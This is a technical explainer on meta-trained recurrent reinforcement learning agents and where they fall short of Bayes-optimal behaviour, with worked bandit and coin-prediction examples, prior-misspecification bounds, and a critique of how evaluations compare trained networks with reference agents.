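# Where meta-trained recurrent agents depart from Bayes-optimal behaviour

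## What is a meta-trained recurrent agent, and why should it be Bayes-optimal?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts, the environment returns a number (the reward) that scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to make well-rewarded actions more frequent. This usually produces an agent for one task, and a new task requires training again from the start. Meta-reinforcement learning instead trains the agent on many related tasks. The aim is for it to adapt to a new task of the same kind within a handful of steps.

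One way to get such an agent is to train a recurrent neural network, whose internal state carries over from each step to the next and serves as a memory. After training, the network's weights stay fixed, and the agent uses that memory to learn about a new task. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), from Berkeley and OpenAI, and *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016), from DeepMind, both described this method. The agents are usually called RL² agents after the first paper, whose title is short for "fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning". Hochreiter and colleagues had trained recurrent networks to learn new functions in their memory in 2001, but those networks received the correct answer to each question one step later, whereas the 2016 agents had to learn from rewards alone. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann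 and Scholz, 2026) counts RL² as the first landmark among meta-learners that rely on memory.

Theorists took an interest in these agents because of the claim that they should be Bayes-optimal if training succeeds completely. This means that no other agent that starts each task without knowing which one it faces could earn more reward on average over the training tasks.

### Two loops

Meta-training consists of a slow loop around a fast one. In the slow loop, the experimenter repeatedly draws a random task and lets the agent act in it for a fixed number of steps (the horizon). A standard reinforcement learning algorithm uses the rewards from all these tasks to gradually change the network's weights. The fast loop runs inside a single task, where the recurrent state changes at every step and the agent's choices change with it.

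For this to work, the network needs to receive the consequences of its own behaviour, so its input at each step contains the current observation, the last action and the reward that followed. When Wang and colleagues removed only the reward input, their agent's performance fell to chance. Duan and colleagues add a flag that marks the end of an episode. A task can consist of several episodes, such as repeated runs through the same maze, and they reset the network's memory only when a new task begins.

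In their first experiment, they trained a network with 48 memory units on 20,000 tasks of 100 steps each. They then set the learning rate to zero and ran the agent on 300 new tasks, so any improvement within a task had to come from the recurrent state.

The quantity that the slow loop tries to raise is the expected return, averaged over tasks:

J(π) = Σ_θ P(θ) · E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T | task θ, policy π ]

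Here π is the policy, a rule that assigns an action (or a probability for each action) to every possible history; θ labels the task; and r₁ to r_T are the rewards up to the horizon T. Many experiments also discount, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ for some γ below 1. The distribution P(θ) is the training prior, and its support is the set of tasks with positive probability. The formula includes no beliefs and no Bayes' rule, and P(θ) only describes how the experimenter generates tasks.

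### What the best possible agent does: a worked example

A bandit is a task with several options, called arms, whose payoffs the agent has to discover by trying them. In a two-armed example, arms A and B each pay 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise. For each new task, the experimenter draws the two probabilities independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, also written Beta(1,1).

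That distribution is the prior, which correctly describes what one can believe about an arm before pulling it. After w wins and l losses, Bayes' rule turns it into the posterior, Beta(1+w, 1+l). The posterior mean, which is also the probability that the next pull wins, is (w+1)/(n+2) after n pulls, as Kaelbling, Littman and Moore note in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning*. The order of wins and losses doesn't affect the posterior, so four numbers, the wins and losses of each arm, are sufficient statistics, meaning they contain everything in the history that bears on the posterior.

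Suppose the agent tries arm A three times and gets two wins, then a loss. The second-to-last column shows the index for a discount factor of 0.99, taken from a table in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015). Arm B is never tried, so its mean stays at 0.50 and its index at 0.8699.

| Results of arm A | Posterior for A | Mean of A | Index of A | Best next pull |
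|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | Beta(1,1) | 0.50 | 0.8699 | either arm |
| win | Beta(2,1) | 0.67 | 0.9102 | A |
| win, win | Beta(3,1) | 0.75 | 0.9285 | A |
| win, win, loss | Beta(3,2) | 0.60 | 0.8268 | B |

After the loss, arm A still has the higher estimated mean, 0.60 against 0.50, but B is the right choice because a pull also provides information. Under the uniform prior, there is a 40% chance that B's true payoff rate exceeds 0.60, and in those cases it averages 0.80. If B is that good, the agent can stay with it for the rest of the task. If B is poor, the agent can return to A after giving up a fraction of one reward. If the fourth pull, on B, is a loss, B's index drops to 0.7005 and A becomes the best choice again.

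The index is called the Gittins index, and *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* (Edwards, 2019) explains it by comparing the uncertain arm with an imaginary safe arm that gives a fixed reward on every pull. The agent may play the uncertain arm for as long as it likes and then switch permanently to the safe one. The index is the fixed reward at which starting with either arm is equally good. For an untried arm with a uniform prior and a discount factor of 0.99, the index is 0.87 per pull, although the arm gives a reward only half the time on average. The index is this high because the agent can drop the arm if it turns out to be poor, and the discount factor leaves the equivalent of about a hundred pulls to benefit from it if it turns out to be good.

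The best choice also depends on how much future remains. With two pulls left and no discounting, the same history favours A. Pulling A first gives an expected total reward of 1.20 and pulling B first gives 1.13, if the second pull is chosen optimally in both cases. A Bayes-optimal agent is therefore optimal only for a stated prior and a stated horizon or discount, and only on average. In a task where B happens to give a reward 10% of the time, an agent that never tried B would have done better.

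According to Villar and colleagues, choosing the arm with the highest Gittins index is optimal when the horizon is infinite, rewards are discounted, the agent pulls one arm at a time, and an arm's state changes only when it is pulled. In the founding papers on meta-trained recurrent agents, Wang and colleagues call the index optimal for a finite horizon, while Duan and colleagues, who used it as one of their benchmarks, correctly restrict its optimality to the discounted infinite case. Since recurrent agents train on tasks of finite length, the index is often a very good approximation to the best policy, but not the best policy itself.

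For a finite horizon the exact solution comes from working backward. With no pulls left, the remaining value V is zero. With some left,

V(counts) = max over arms { ρ · [1 + V(counts after a win)] + (1 − ρ) · V(counts after a loss) }

where ρ is the posterior mean of the arm in question. This is easy to write down and expensive to compute. By the formula that Villar and colleagues give for the discounted version, three arms and a cut-off at 100 pulls take about 1.1 billion evaluations, against 4,851 for the index method. The index method, however, needs independent arms, and most interesting tasks are not bandits at all. A procedure that arrives at the Bayes-optimal policy without anyone computing a posterior would therefore be worth a lot.

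### Why training should lead there

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that meta-training is such a procedure. They start from the definition of the Bayes-optimal policy, which maximises expected return when the task comes from the prior. That expected return is J(π), the formula above. The slow loop cannot compute J exactly, because it would have to sum over all tasks and outcomes. Instead, it randomly samples tasks and averages the returns, which gives a Monte Carlo estimate of J. With enough sampled tasks, the estimate approaches J, and a policy that maximises it approaches the Bayes-optimal policy for the training prior.

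The second part of the argument explains how a network can come to act on a posterior that appears nowhere in its training. The network's input never includes the identity of the task, so two tasks that have produced the same history so far must get the same response. Across a million training tasks in which the agent pulls A three times, about one in twelve will show win, win, loss. Arms with a middling-to-high payoff rate are over-represented in this group, since a poor arm seldom wins twice in three pulls and an excellent one seldom loses. The payoff rates within the group follow Beta(3,2), which is the posterior that Bayes' rule gives for this history, and the next pull of A pays in 60% of the cases. Ortega and colleagues describe such training data as already filtered. This depends on the agent choosing its actions from the history alone, so that its choice of arm carries no further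 information about the task.

What the agent does after win, win, loss affects its return only in the group of tasks that produced that history. The action with the best average outcome over the group, counting future rewards and assuming good choices later on, is by definition the best action under the posterior. The same holds for every other history, so raising the average return pushes the policy toward the Bayes-optimal action at every history reached in training.

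The network must also distinguish between histories that differ in relevant ways, so its memory has to encode sufficient statistics in some form. To illustrate this, Ortega and colleagues trained a network of 20 memory cells to predict tosses of a coin with unknown bias. When they plotted the network's internal states, these formed a lattice much like the one that the counts of heads and tails would form. The encoding need not be minimal, though. Training does not require heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads to share one memory state, even though they call for the same prediction, and different training runs can settle on different encodings.

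The conclusion also depends on training for reward. If the experimenter instead trains the network to predict an expert's action for each task, the network approximates Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the probability that it is the best one. Ortega and colleagues note that this strategy handles uncertainty but is not Bayes-optimal.

### The same agent, described as acting on a hidden state

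Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, give a second description that leads to the same conclusion. They treat the whole collection of tasks as a partially observable Markov decision process, a single environment that the agent can observe only in part. In the usual theory of such environments, the agent keeps a belief state, which is a probability for each possible value of the hidden part, and uses it to choose actions. Here the hidden part is the identity of the current task, which stays the same until the task ends, so the belief state is the posterior over tasks. At each step the agent multiplies the old probability of each task by the likelihood of the latest observation and reward under that task, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. On this view, the recurrent layer estimates the belief and the output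 layer is a policy that maps beliefs to actions.

To test the idea, Alver and Precup built a bandit with only two possible tasks. Either the first arm always gives a reward and the second never does, or the reverse. Each task lasts ten pulls. The trained recurrent agent picked an arm at random, then stayed with whichever arm the first result showed to be rewarding, for an average reward of 9.5 out of 10, which is optimal. Alver and Precup then trained a second agent whose memory they erased after every pull, but whose input included the identity of the task from the second pull on. It behaved the same way as the first agent. The two kinds of agent also behaved alike in a corridor with a goal at one end or the other. They conclude that the ordinary agent's memory carries forward a belief about the task.

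The experiments are consistent with that conclusion but test it only weakly. One pull removes all uncertainty in this bandit, so the belief takes only three values (no idea, first arm, second arm), and an agent that only remembered which arm had given a reward would pass. The bandit never produces graded uncertainty, such as a Beta(3,2) belief, which is where exploration becomes difficult. The description is still useful because it separates two jobs that one network has to do together, keeping counts and acting on them. An agent can keep accurate counts but act on them badly, for instance by always choosing the arm with the higher mean, or it can explore sensibly given counts that it remembers imprecisely.

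### What the argument assumes

The reasoning of Ortega and colleagues is sound for the exact maximiser of the objective, but a trained network may not be that maximiser. Extending the reasoning to a trained network requires three assumptions, each of which can fail while the others hold.

The network must be able to represent the optimal policy, and whether it can depends largely on its memory. In the two-armed bandit, it only needs to remember the counts. After 20 pulls, there are about a trillion possible histories but only 1,771 different sets of counts. When the order of events matters, counts are not enough, and in the worst case the number of histories that the network must treat differently grows exponentially with the length of the task.

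Training has to find that policy, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption". Whether it holds depends on the network's built-in biases, the shape of the loss landscape, the optimiser and the memory capacity. Reinforcement learning adds a complication because the agent's own current, imperfect policy generates its training data, whereas a predictor's data come from the tasks alone. The recipe in their paper starts from random behaviour and gradually makes the policy more decisive, so that it tries inferior branches before it commits, but the right pace has to be found by trial and error. Practical training also tends to change the objective. Wang and colleagues added a bonus for random choice in their bandit experiments and faded it to zero. While such a bonus applies, the policy that maximises the training objective may not be Bayes-optimal. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues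 later tested the theory on small tasks in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), and they attach the same two conditions to their own result, that the network can represent the optimal policy and that training converges to it.

Finally, training has to include the histories on which the agent is later tested. The objective weights each history by how often it occurs, and Ortega and colleagues claim a close match only for the most probable ones. For inputs that never came up in training, including tasks longer than the training horizon, the agent's behaviour depends on how the network generalises. The agent can depart from Bayes-optimal behaviour even in a familiar task. Suppose an experimenter gives the agent from the worked example the history win, win, loss, win, all on arm A. The index of A is now 0.8533, still below the 0.8699 of the untried arm B, so B remains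 the right choice. But an agent that had learned the optimal policy would have left A after the loss, so it would never have produced this history itself. It may have seen the history early in training, when its choices were close to random, and hardly at all since. If it now chooses A, the mistake doesn't reduce the return it was trained to maximise.

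## When is a failure a departure from Bayes-optimality?

A poor choice is a departure from Bayes-optimality only if the Bayes-optimal agent for the same training prior would have chosen something better after the same history. A low score doesn't by itself show that training failed, because the Bayes-optimal agent also does badly on some tasks, and it can do badly on nearly all of them if they come from a different distribution than its prior describes.

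An agent can score poorly in three situations. It may infer correctly from its training prior when the world differs from that prior. It may fall short on the kinds of tasks it met throughout training. Or it may meet a history so rare in training that the objective hardly constrains its response. A wrong prior alone is never a departure from Bayes-optimality, however much reward the agent loses, but the other two situations can involve one.

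### Correct inference from the wrong prior

The difference is easiest to see in coin-toss prediction, because the network's predictions don't affect which tosses it observes. Suppose the experimenter draws the bias of each training coin (its probability of heads) from Beta(1,5), which has a mean of 1/6. After h heads in n tosses, the Bayes-optimal prediction for the next toss is (h+1)/(n+6). The experimenter then tests the network on a coin with bias 0.9 and gets nine heads in ten tosses. The Bayes-optimal prediction under the training prior is 10/16 = 0.625. Under a uniform prior, Beta(1,1), it would be 10/12 = 0.833.

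A network that predicts 0.625 is wrong about this coin but still Bayes-optimal for its prior. Nine heads in ten tosses occur in about one training episode in 600, and the coins in those episodes have an average bias of 0.625. Most of them have moderate biases and landed heads unusually often by chance, since only one training coin in 100,000 has a bias above 0.9. A network that predicted 0.833 would be closer to the test coin's true bias but would depart from Bayes-optimality.

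The choice of benchmark matters just as much when the test coin is unremarkable. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) first trains a neural network on coins with uniformly distributed biases. The exact Bayes predictor for these coins is Laplace's rule, (h+1)/(n+2), where h is the number of heads in n tosses. The paper then adapts the network to a single coin with bias 0.2, for which the best prediction is a constant 0.2 from the first toss. Before this adaptation, a network that matched Laplace's rule exactly would start at 0.5 and reach 11/52, or about 0.21, after ten heads in 50 tosses. It would predict the early tosses worse on average than the constant, even though it was Bayes-optimal for the coins it was trained on.

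Bayes-optimality does not require special caution in unfamiliar situations. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes Bayes-optimal agents as neutral towards ambiguity, because they act in new situations "as if the uncertainty were known". The paper proposes changes to meta-training that produce agents which act differently when they recognise that they lack knowledge. Such an agent may well be safer, but its caution is a departure from Bayes-optimality when it lowers the expected return under the training prior.

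### When evidence corrects the prior, and when it cannot

The Beta(1,5) prior has the same effect as six imaginary tosses, one head and five tails, so real tosses soon outweigh it. According to Ortega and colleagues, Bayesian predictions converge to the true probabilities as long as the true task is among the hypotheses. They also give a convergence rate in terms of log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome. If the prior gives the true coin a probability P, the predictor's total log-loss exceeds that of someone who knows the coin by at most log(1/P), however many tosses follow. For a prior probability of one in a thousand, this limit is 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

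This guarantee no longer holds when the true coin lies outside the support. Suppose every training coin has a bias of either 0.2 or 0.5, with equal chance, and the test coin has a bias of 0.9. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.5 by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Nine heads and a tail give odds of about 2,400 to 1. A coin with bias 0.5 would rarely produce these tosses, but a coin with bias 0.2 would produce them even more rarely, so the posterior puts almost all its probability on 0.5.

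| Tosses so far, 90% heads | Prediction from Beta(1,1) | Prediction from Beta(1,5) | Prediction from "0.2 or 0.5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.350 |
| 10 | 0.833 | 0.625 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.892 | 0.858 | 0.500 |
| 1,000 | 0.899 | 0.896 | 0.500 |

With the two-coin prior, the long-run prediction depends on whether the coin's true bias, b, is above or below about 0.34. Each toss changes the log odds of 0.5 against 0.2 by an average of b·ln 2.5 + (1−b)·ln 0.625. This is positive when b is above the threshold, so the posterior settles on 0.5. Below the threshold, it settles on 0.2. In both cases it settles on the hypothesis with the smaller expected log-loss on the real coin, even if that hypothesis describes the coin poorly. If the true bias is 0.9, predicting 0.5 adds an average of 0.37 nats of loss per toss indefinitely. Within 20 tosses, the expected total exceeds the most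 extra loss that could result from giving the true bias a prior probability of one in a thousand.

### How much return a wrong prior can cost

Log-loss measures predictions, and an agent in a bandit needs a bound on reward. Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, prove one for an agent that is exactly Bayes-optimal for a prior f̂ while the tasks really come from f. They state it for costs, but it applies equally to rewards:

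loss of return ≤ 2 · C · T · ‖f − f̂‖₁

Here C is the largest possible reward per step, T is the horizon, and ‖f − f̂‖₁ is the total area between the two densities, which ranges from 0 to 2. No task can contribute more than C·T, so for any fixed policy, replacing f with f̂ changes the average return by at most C·T·‖f − f̂‖₁. The policy that is best under f̂ therefore loses at most that much when tasks come from f instead. The policy that is best under f likewise loses at most that much under f̂, where it cannot beat the policy chosen for f̂. Adding the two possible losses gives the factor of 2 in the bound.

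In *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) study the same problem, mainly for Thompson sampling, which acts at each step on a single task drawn from the posterior. They measure the distance between two priors by total variation (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities the priors give to any set of tasks. This distance is half the area in the bound of Rimon and colleagues. If the arms' mean rewards differ by at most B and the horizon is H, Thompson sampling loses at most 2H²·TV·B by using the wrong prior instead of the right one.

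The bound grows with the square of the horizon because errors accumulate. On average, the wrong prior shifts the choice at each step by at most 2·TV, so over H steps the course of the episode shifts by at most 2H·TV, and an episode that goes differently can lose up to H·B. Simchowitz and colleagues construct priors, for bandits with many more arms than pulls, under which Thompson sampling loses about H²·TV/2, so the quadratic growth isn't just an artefact of the proof.

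Suppose two priors differ by 0.01 in total variation and each reward lies between 0 and 1. With ten pulls, the bound is 0.4 for the exact Bayes-optimal agent and 2 for Thompson sampling. With 100 pulls, the bounds are 4 and 200, and the bound of 200 is useless because the total reward cannot exceed 100.

The decision rule therefore matters as well as the prior. The Thompson result extends to rules whose action probabilities change only slightly when the posterior changes slightly, but not to every rule. Simchowitz and colleagues give the counterexample of a rule that always pulls a certain arm if the prior gives any probability to that arm being the best. The exact Bayes-optimal agent can also switch arms after a tiny change in belief, but only where the two arms are almost equally good under its prior, so its bound can still be the tighter one.

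These guarantees concern averages over the true distribution of tasks, and they only help when the two priors are close. The total variation distance between Beta(1,5) and Beta(1,1) is 0.53, so for a bandit arm drawn from one instead of the other, the first bound exceeds all the reward available. For a single test task the bound is always uninformative, because a distribution concentrated on one point has a total variation distance of 1 from any continuous prior. Simchowitz and colleagues note that, informally, over a very long horizon it is enough for the prior to contain a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives the real environment some small probability. Short tasks leave little time to correct a wrong prior, and in a bandit the agent may stop pulling the arm that would provide the evidence.

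When the exact agent for the training prior is computable, nobody needs to rely on bounds. An experimenter can run it on the test tasks and split the shortfall into two parts:

- the return of the best agent for the test distribution minus the return of the exact agent for the training prior, which is the cost of the wrong prior;
- the return of the exact agent for the training prior minus the return of the trained network, which is the effect of departures.

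The second part can be negative, because a network that departs from its training prior may happen to do better on the test tasks than the exact agent. For example, the prediction of 0.833 did better on the coin with bias 0.9.

### Falling short on ordinary tasks

Some failures are clear departures from Bayes-optimality. Suppose an agent trained on the two-armed bandit from the worked example stays with arm A after two wins followed by a loss, when it should try arm B. The test tasks come from the training distribution, so a mistaken prior can't explain the error. This history can come up in one task out of twelve, so the agent also had many chances to correct the error during training. The cause must be the network or its training.

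How much such a mistake matters follows from an exact identity, the performance-difference lemma. Without discounting, and with J for the expected return on training tasks,

J(π\*) − J(π) = Σ_h P_π(h) · Δ(h)

In this formula, π\* is the Bayes-optimal policy and π is the agent's policy. P_π(h) is the probability that the agent reaches history h in a training task, and Δ(h) is the expected return lost if the agent makes its own choice at h and every later choice is optimal. Every Δ(h) is zero or positive, and a history contributes to the shortfall in proportion to how often it occurs. The training algorithm therefore gets a strong signal from a moderate mistake in one task out of twelve, but almost none from a far worse mistake in one task out of a million.

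### Histories that training hardly constrains

The two-coin prior shows how weak that signal can get. Under this prior, 18 or more heads in 20 tosses occur in about one training episode in 10,000, almost always with the coin of bias 0.5. With the test coin of bias 0.9, they occur in about two episodes out of three. A test on this coin therefore mostly evaluates the network on head counts that were very rare in training.

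Suppose training episodes last 21 tosses, and that after 18 or more heads in the first 20 the network predicts 0.9 for the last toss, where the exact answer is 0.5. This error adds 0.51 nats to the expected loss whenever it occurs, but only about 0.00005 nats when averaged over all training episodes. Predicting 0.36 instead of the correct 0.35 at the start of every episode adds about 0.0002 nats per episode. The small error at the start therefore contributes about four times as much to the training loss as the large error at the end.

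Training also uses sampled episodes, so a rare history may hardly appear. Ortega and colleagues trained their small coin predictor on 1,000 batches of 100 episodes each, so an event that occurs in one of every 10,000 episodes would appear about ten times.

The network's prediction after such a history depends on how it extends the pattern it learned from common histories, where more heads mean a higher prediction, up to a ceiling of 0.5. It may have learned the ceiling, or it may have learned a curve that fits the common histories and keeps rising beyond them. A prediction of 0.9 would be a departure from Bayes-optimality, but also a good guess about the coin. The general theory does not determine which of these will happen. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025), a study of how to steer trained sequence predictors with a chosen prefix, similarly notes that the theory implies a match with the Bayes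 predictor on sequences from the training distribution, but does not predict which prefixes work best when the data come from a different distribution.

Bayes' rule still gives a correct answer after 18 heads in 20, because either training coin could have produced them, but it gives none for a history that no training task can produce. In the bandit that Alver and Precup used, one arm always gives a reward and the other never does. Suppose an experimenter changes the task so that arm A gives a reward on the first pull and none on the second. This history has zero probability under both training tasks, so calculating the posterior with Bayes' rule means dividing zero by zero. Simchowitz and colleagues allow the posterior in such a case to be any distribution, and suggest the original prior as a possible default. The history also has zero weight in the agent's expected return, so no response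 to it can be a departure from Bayes-optimality.

The posterior can therefore be defined even when a test task is outside the support. The two-coin prior excludes the coin with bias 0.9, but the posterior is still defined after any finite sequence of that coin's tosses. It is also defined for histories that are missing from training only because the agent's own choices avoid them, like the win, win, loss, win on arm A. The posterior depends on the actions and rewards in the history, regardless of which algorithm chose the actions.

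### How to measure a departure

A step-by-step comparison of two agents is meaningful only if both have seen the same actions and rewards. For example, two copies of one Bayes-optimal agent might play the same two-armed bandit, with uniform payoff rates and independently drawn rewards. Both pull arm A first. If one wins and the other loses, the winner stays with A and the loser switches to B. Their second pulls therefore differ in a third of all tasks, even though the agents are identical. Mikulik and colleagues avoid this problem when they compare the internal workings of a trained network and a Bayes-optimal agent. They let the trained network play and then feed its actions and rewards to the Bayes-optimal agent, so both have the same history at every step.

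Even on identical histories, counting how often an agent chooses the same arm as the reference can mislead, because an agent that agrees more often can still earn less. In Alver and Precup's bandit, which has ten pulls per task, the two arms are tied on the first pull. An agent that always starts with A agrees with a reference that always starts with B on nine pulls out of ten, and both average a return of 9.5. An agent that starts on the same arm as the reference, but tries that arm once more before switching if the first pull fails, agrees on 95% of pulls but averages only 9.0.

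For this reason, Mikulik and colleagues compare rewards in their bandit tasks, using the absolute value of the average difference in total reward over 500 episodes. For predictions, where the optimum is unique, they compare the probabilities directly. The reward measure ignores harmless differences between optimal policies, but taking the absolute value creates two problems. Random variation in the rewards gives even a perfect agent a small positive score, and a network that earned more than the reference would look the same as one that earned less. A network could earn more because the reference uses the Gittins index, which is only an approximation for their episodes of 20 pulls. It is better to keep the sign and report the margin of error.

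A gap in return also needs a scale, such as the loss of a random agent on the same tasks. If two arms differ by only 0.01 in payoff rate, even an agent that chooses at random loses just 0.005 per pull, so a tiny gap is weak evidence that an agent is good.

The reference must also use the prior that the agent was trained on. Suppose a network trained on Beta(1,5) coins sees nine heads in ten flips. If an evaluator compares it with Laplace's rule, the correct prediction of 0.625 looks like an error, and a faulty prediction of 0.833 looks perfect. In bandit tasks, the prior must include the correlations between arms as well as each arm's average payoff. Simchowitz and colleagues tested Thompson sampling on a six-armed bandit in which the payoffs of arms in the same group rise and fall together. A version that learned only the average payoffs performed much worse than one that also learned the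 correlations. A reference that ignored the correlations would be too weak, and a suboptimal agent could look optimal next to it.

The number of training tasks matters too. Rimon and colleagues describe a task where an agent must find a goal on a semicircle. If the goal can be anywhere on it, the Bayes-optimal agent searches along the arc. But if training uses the same 20 sampled goals throughout, the training prior consists of those 20 points, and an agent that checks only them may be optimal for it. If it is, it fails on a new goal because its prior is wrong. Rimon and colleagues smooth the estimated distribution so that it also covers goals between the sampled ones, and report better performance on unseen tasks.

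Since almost any single choice is optimal under some prior, the evaluator has to fix the reference prior before looking at the agent's behaviour. The evaluator can later find the effective prior that best describes the agent, but a good fit does not mean the agent behaved optimally under the training prior.

If the reference assumes a different horizon or discount from the one the agent was trained for, it can create apparent departures and hide real ones. In the worked example, the index favoured B after two wins and a loss on arm A, but A was better with only two pulls left. An evaluator who applies the index up to the end of a short task will therefore count correct final choices as failures to explore. If the evaluator instead judges an agent trained for long tasks by a reference computed for only two remaining pulls, the agent will look optimal after this history even if it never explores.

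The evaluator also has to choose which histories to test. Testing on the agent's own histories, weighted by how often they occur, measures how much return it loses on training tasks. But these histories leave out every situation that the agent's behaviour keeps it from reaching, and Mikulik and colleagues say the main obstacle to using their method on more complex agents is covering enough of the possible experiences. Histories from random play, or ones that the experimenter constructs, cover more situations, but they give rare situations more weight than training did. If an evaluator averages over both kinds, a well-trained agent that responds oddly to rare histories can get the same score as one that makes small mistakes everywhere.

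## How close do agents come where the optimal policy can be computed?

On small tasks, trained agents come very close to the Bayes-optimal agent. The most detailed evidence comes from Mikulik and colleagues (2020), who compared the behaviour and memory of recurrent networks with known solutions on fourteen tasks. A broader set of tasks from 2025 includes two on which ordinary meta-training clearly falls short of the optimum, although the same architecture reaches it when its memory gets a different training signal.

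### Fourteen tasks with known solutions

In ten of Mikulik and colleagues' tasks, the network receives a series of random draws and predicts the next one. The draws are coin tosses, three-way categories, or numbers from an exponential or normal distribution, with two or three training priors for each kind. The other four tasks are two-armed bandits, two with rewards of 0 or 1 and two with normally distributed rewards. Every episode lasts 20 steps.

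The networks have an input layer, a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer (a common type of recurrent layer), and an output layer. The bandit agents have 256 units in each layer and trained for 100 million steps, or five million episodes. Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks per task from different random starting weights and report the median.

Prediction error was measured as the extra log-loss, summed over the 20 steps, from using the network's probabilities when the Bayes-optimal predictor's are correct. On coins with uniformly distributed biases, training reduced this total from 3.18 nats to 0.006. Across all ten prediction tasks, the trained networks' totals ranged from 0.001 to 0.066 nats.

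For the bandits, they measured the difference in reward between the network and the reference:

| Prior for the two arms | Gap, untrained | Gap, trained | Trained gap × 20 pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win probabilities, both Beta(1,1) | 0.109 | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| Win probabilities, Beta(2,1) and Beta(1,2) | 0.151 | 0.004 | 0.08 |
| Average payoffs, both Normal(0,1) | 0.415 | 0.010 | 0.20 |
| Average payoffs, both Normal(0,0.1) | 0.083 | 0.002 | 0.04 |

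The published formula for this gap adds up the rewards of all 20 pulls, but the numbers only make sense as averages per pull. On the bandit with uniform win probabilities, an untrained network earns about 0.5 per pull, or 10 per episode. A simple rule is to pull arm A once, then stay with A for the rest of the episode after a win or switch to B for the rest after a loss. The later pulls win with an average probability of 7/12, so this rule earns about 11.6 per episode. The optimal agent must therefore beat an untrained network by at least 1.6 per episode, far more than the reported 0.109. Per pull, the difference must lie between 0.08 and 0.17, a range that includes 0.109. The upper limit is for an agent that knows the better arm from the start.

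On all four bandits, the trained agents' gap to the optimal policy is 2% to 5% of the untrained agents' gap. This comparison overstates the trained agents' success on the bandit with unequal priors. Its first arm is better on average, so an agent that always pulls that arm, without learning, earns 0.667 per pull, while an agent that knew both win probabilities would earn 0.70. Learning within the task can therefore add at most 0.033 per pull, and the trained agents' gap of 0.004 is at least a tenth of that.

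The ten training runs differed early on but ended with nearly the same behaviour. Mikulik and colleagues also tested networks without recurrent memory, which received only a window of recent steps as input. Short windows made performance much worse. On some tasks, a window as long as the episode restored almost all of the lost performance, but on others the gains levelled off.

### How good is the reference?

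Working backward from the last pull gives the exact policy for 20 pulls. Mikulik and colleagues give this recursion, call it intractable to compute naively, and use Gittins indices with a discount factor of 0.95 instead. The index assumes that the pulls go on forever. Pulls after the 20th carry 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the total weight, so the reference agent explores partly to improve its choices on pulls that never happen. This matters most on the last few pulls, where the index still includes a bonus for uncertainty.

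*Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) studies a different index, which depends on the number of rounds left and approaches the estimated mean as the end nears. For two arms with normally distributed rewards, the paper supports using this index in place of the optimal policy with both theory and experiments. *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016) includes a similar comparison for two-armed Bernoulli bandits of up to 70 pulls, based on a million simulated games. Neither result covers the fixed-discount index used as the reference here.

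The comparison also mixes three objectives. Training maximises discounted reward over 20 pulls, plus a small bonus for random choice. The index policy maximises discounted reward over infinitely many pulls. The published gap is measured over 20 pulls without discounting. A policy that is optimal for one objective can be slightly suboptimal for another.

An exact reference would have been easy to compute for the two bandits with win-or-lose rewards. Only the counts of wins and losses on each arm matter, and over 20 pulls the agent can face just 8,855 combinations of them before a pull. Backward recursion can work through these combinations instead of following each of the trillion or so possible histories separately. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, argues that researchers commonly underestimate how large a problem of this type they can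 solve exactly. He also recommends backward recursion for evaluating policies, because it gives their expected reward without simulation noise.

An agent whose reward per episode is within 0.1 of the index policy's has clearly learned to explore. But a gap this small doesn't measure the agent's distance from the optimum, because the index policy may fall short of it by a similar amount.

### Translating one memory into the other

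Two agents can behave alike for different reasons, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared the agents' internal states. They used the notion of simulation from theoretical computer science. One machine simulates another if a consistent translation maps every state of the second to a state of the first, so that both move through matching states and give the same outputs. If each simulates the other, they are computationally equivalent.

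A neural network's memory consists of continuous numbers, so the test can only be approximate. It has four steps:

1. The trained network plays, and the optimal agent receives the same actions and rewards. Both memories are recorded at every step.
2. The network's memory, 512 numbers for a bandit agent, is reduced to its main directions of variation (principal components). The number of components equals the number of sufficient statistics, which is four for a two-armed bandit.
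3. A second neural network learns to translate one memory into the other. Its error on new episodes is the state error.
4. The translated memory replaces the receiving agent's own memory, and that agent's output rule chooses the action. The resulting difference in reward is the output gap.

When they translated the network's memory into the optimal agent's, the output gap was small on all four bandits. In the opposite direction, it was often large:

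| Bandit | Output gap, network → optimal | Output gap, optimal → network | State error, optimal → network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Beta(1,1) | 0.002 | 0.104 | 0.021 |
| Beta(2,1) and Beta(1,2) | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.095 |
| Both Normal(0,1) | 0.011 | 0.430 | 0.018 |
| Both Normal(0,0.1) | 0.003 | 0.068 | 0.059 |

The optimal agent therefore simulates the network well, but the network often fails to simulate the optimal agent. The gap of 0.430 is about as large as that of an untrained network on the same bandit (0.415), so the trained network loses practically everything it gained from training when it uses the translated memory. The small gap of 0.008 on the bandit with unequal priors is weak evidence of success, since a network that always pulled the first arm would have a gap of at most 0.033 there.

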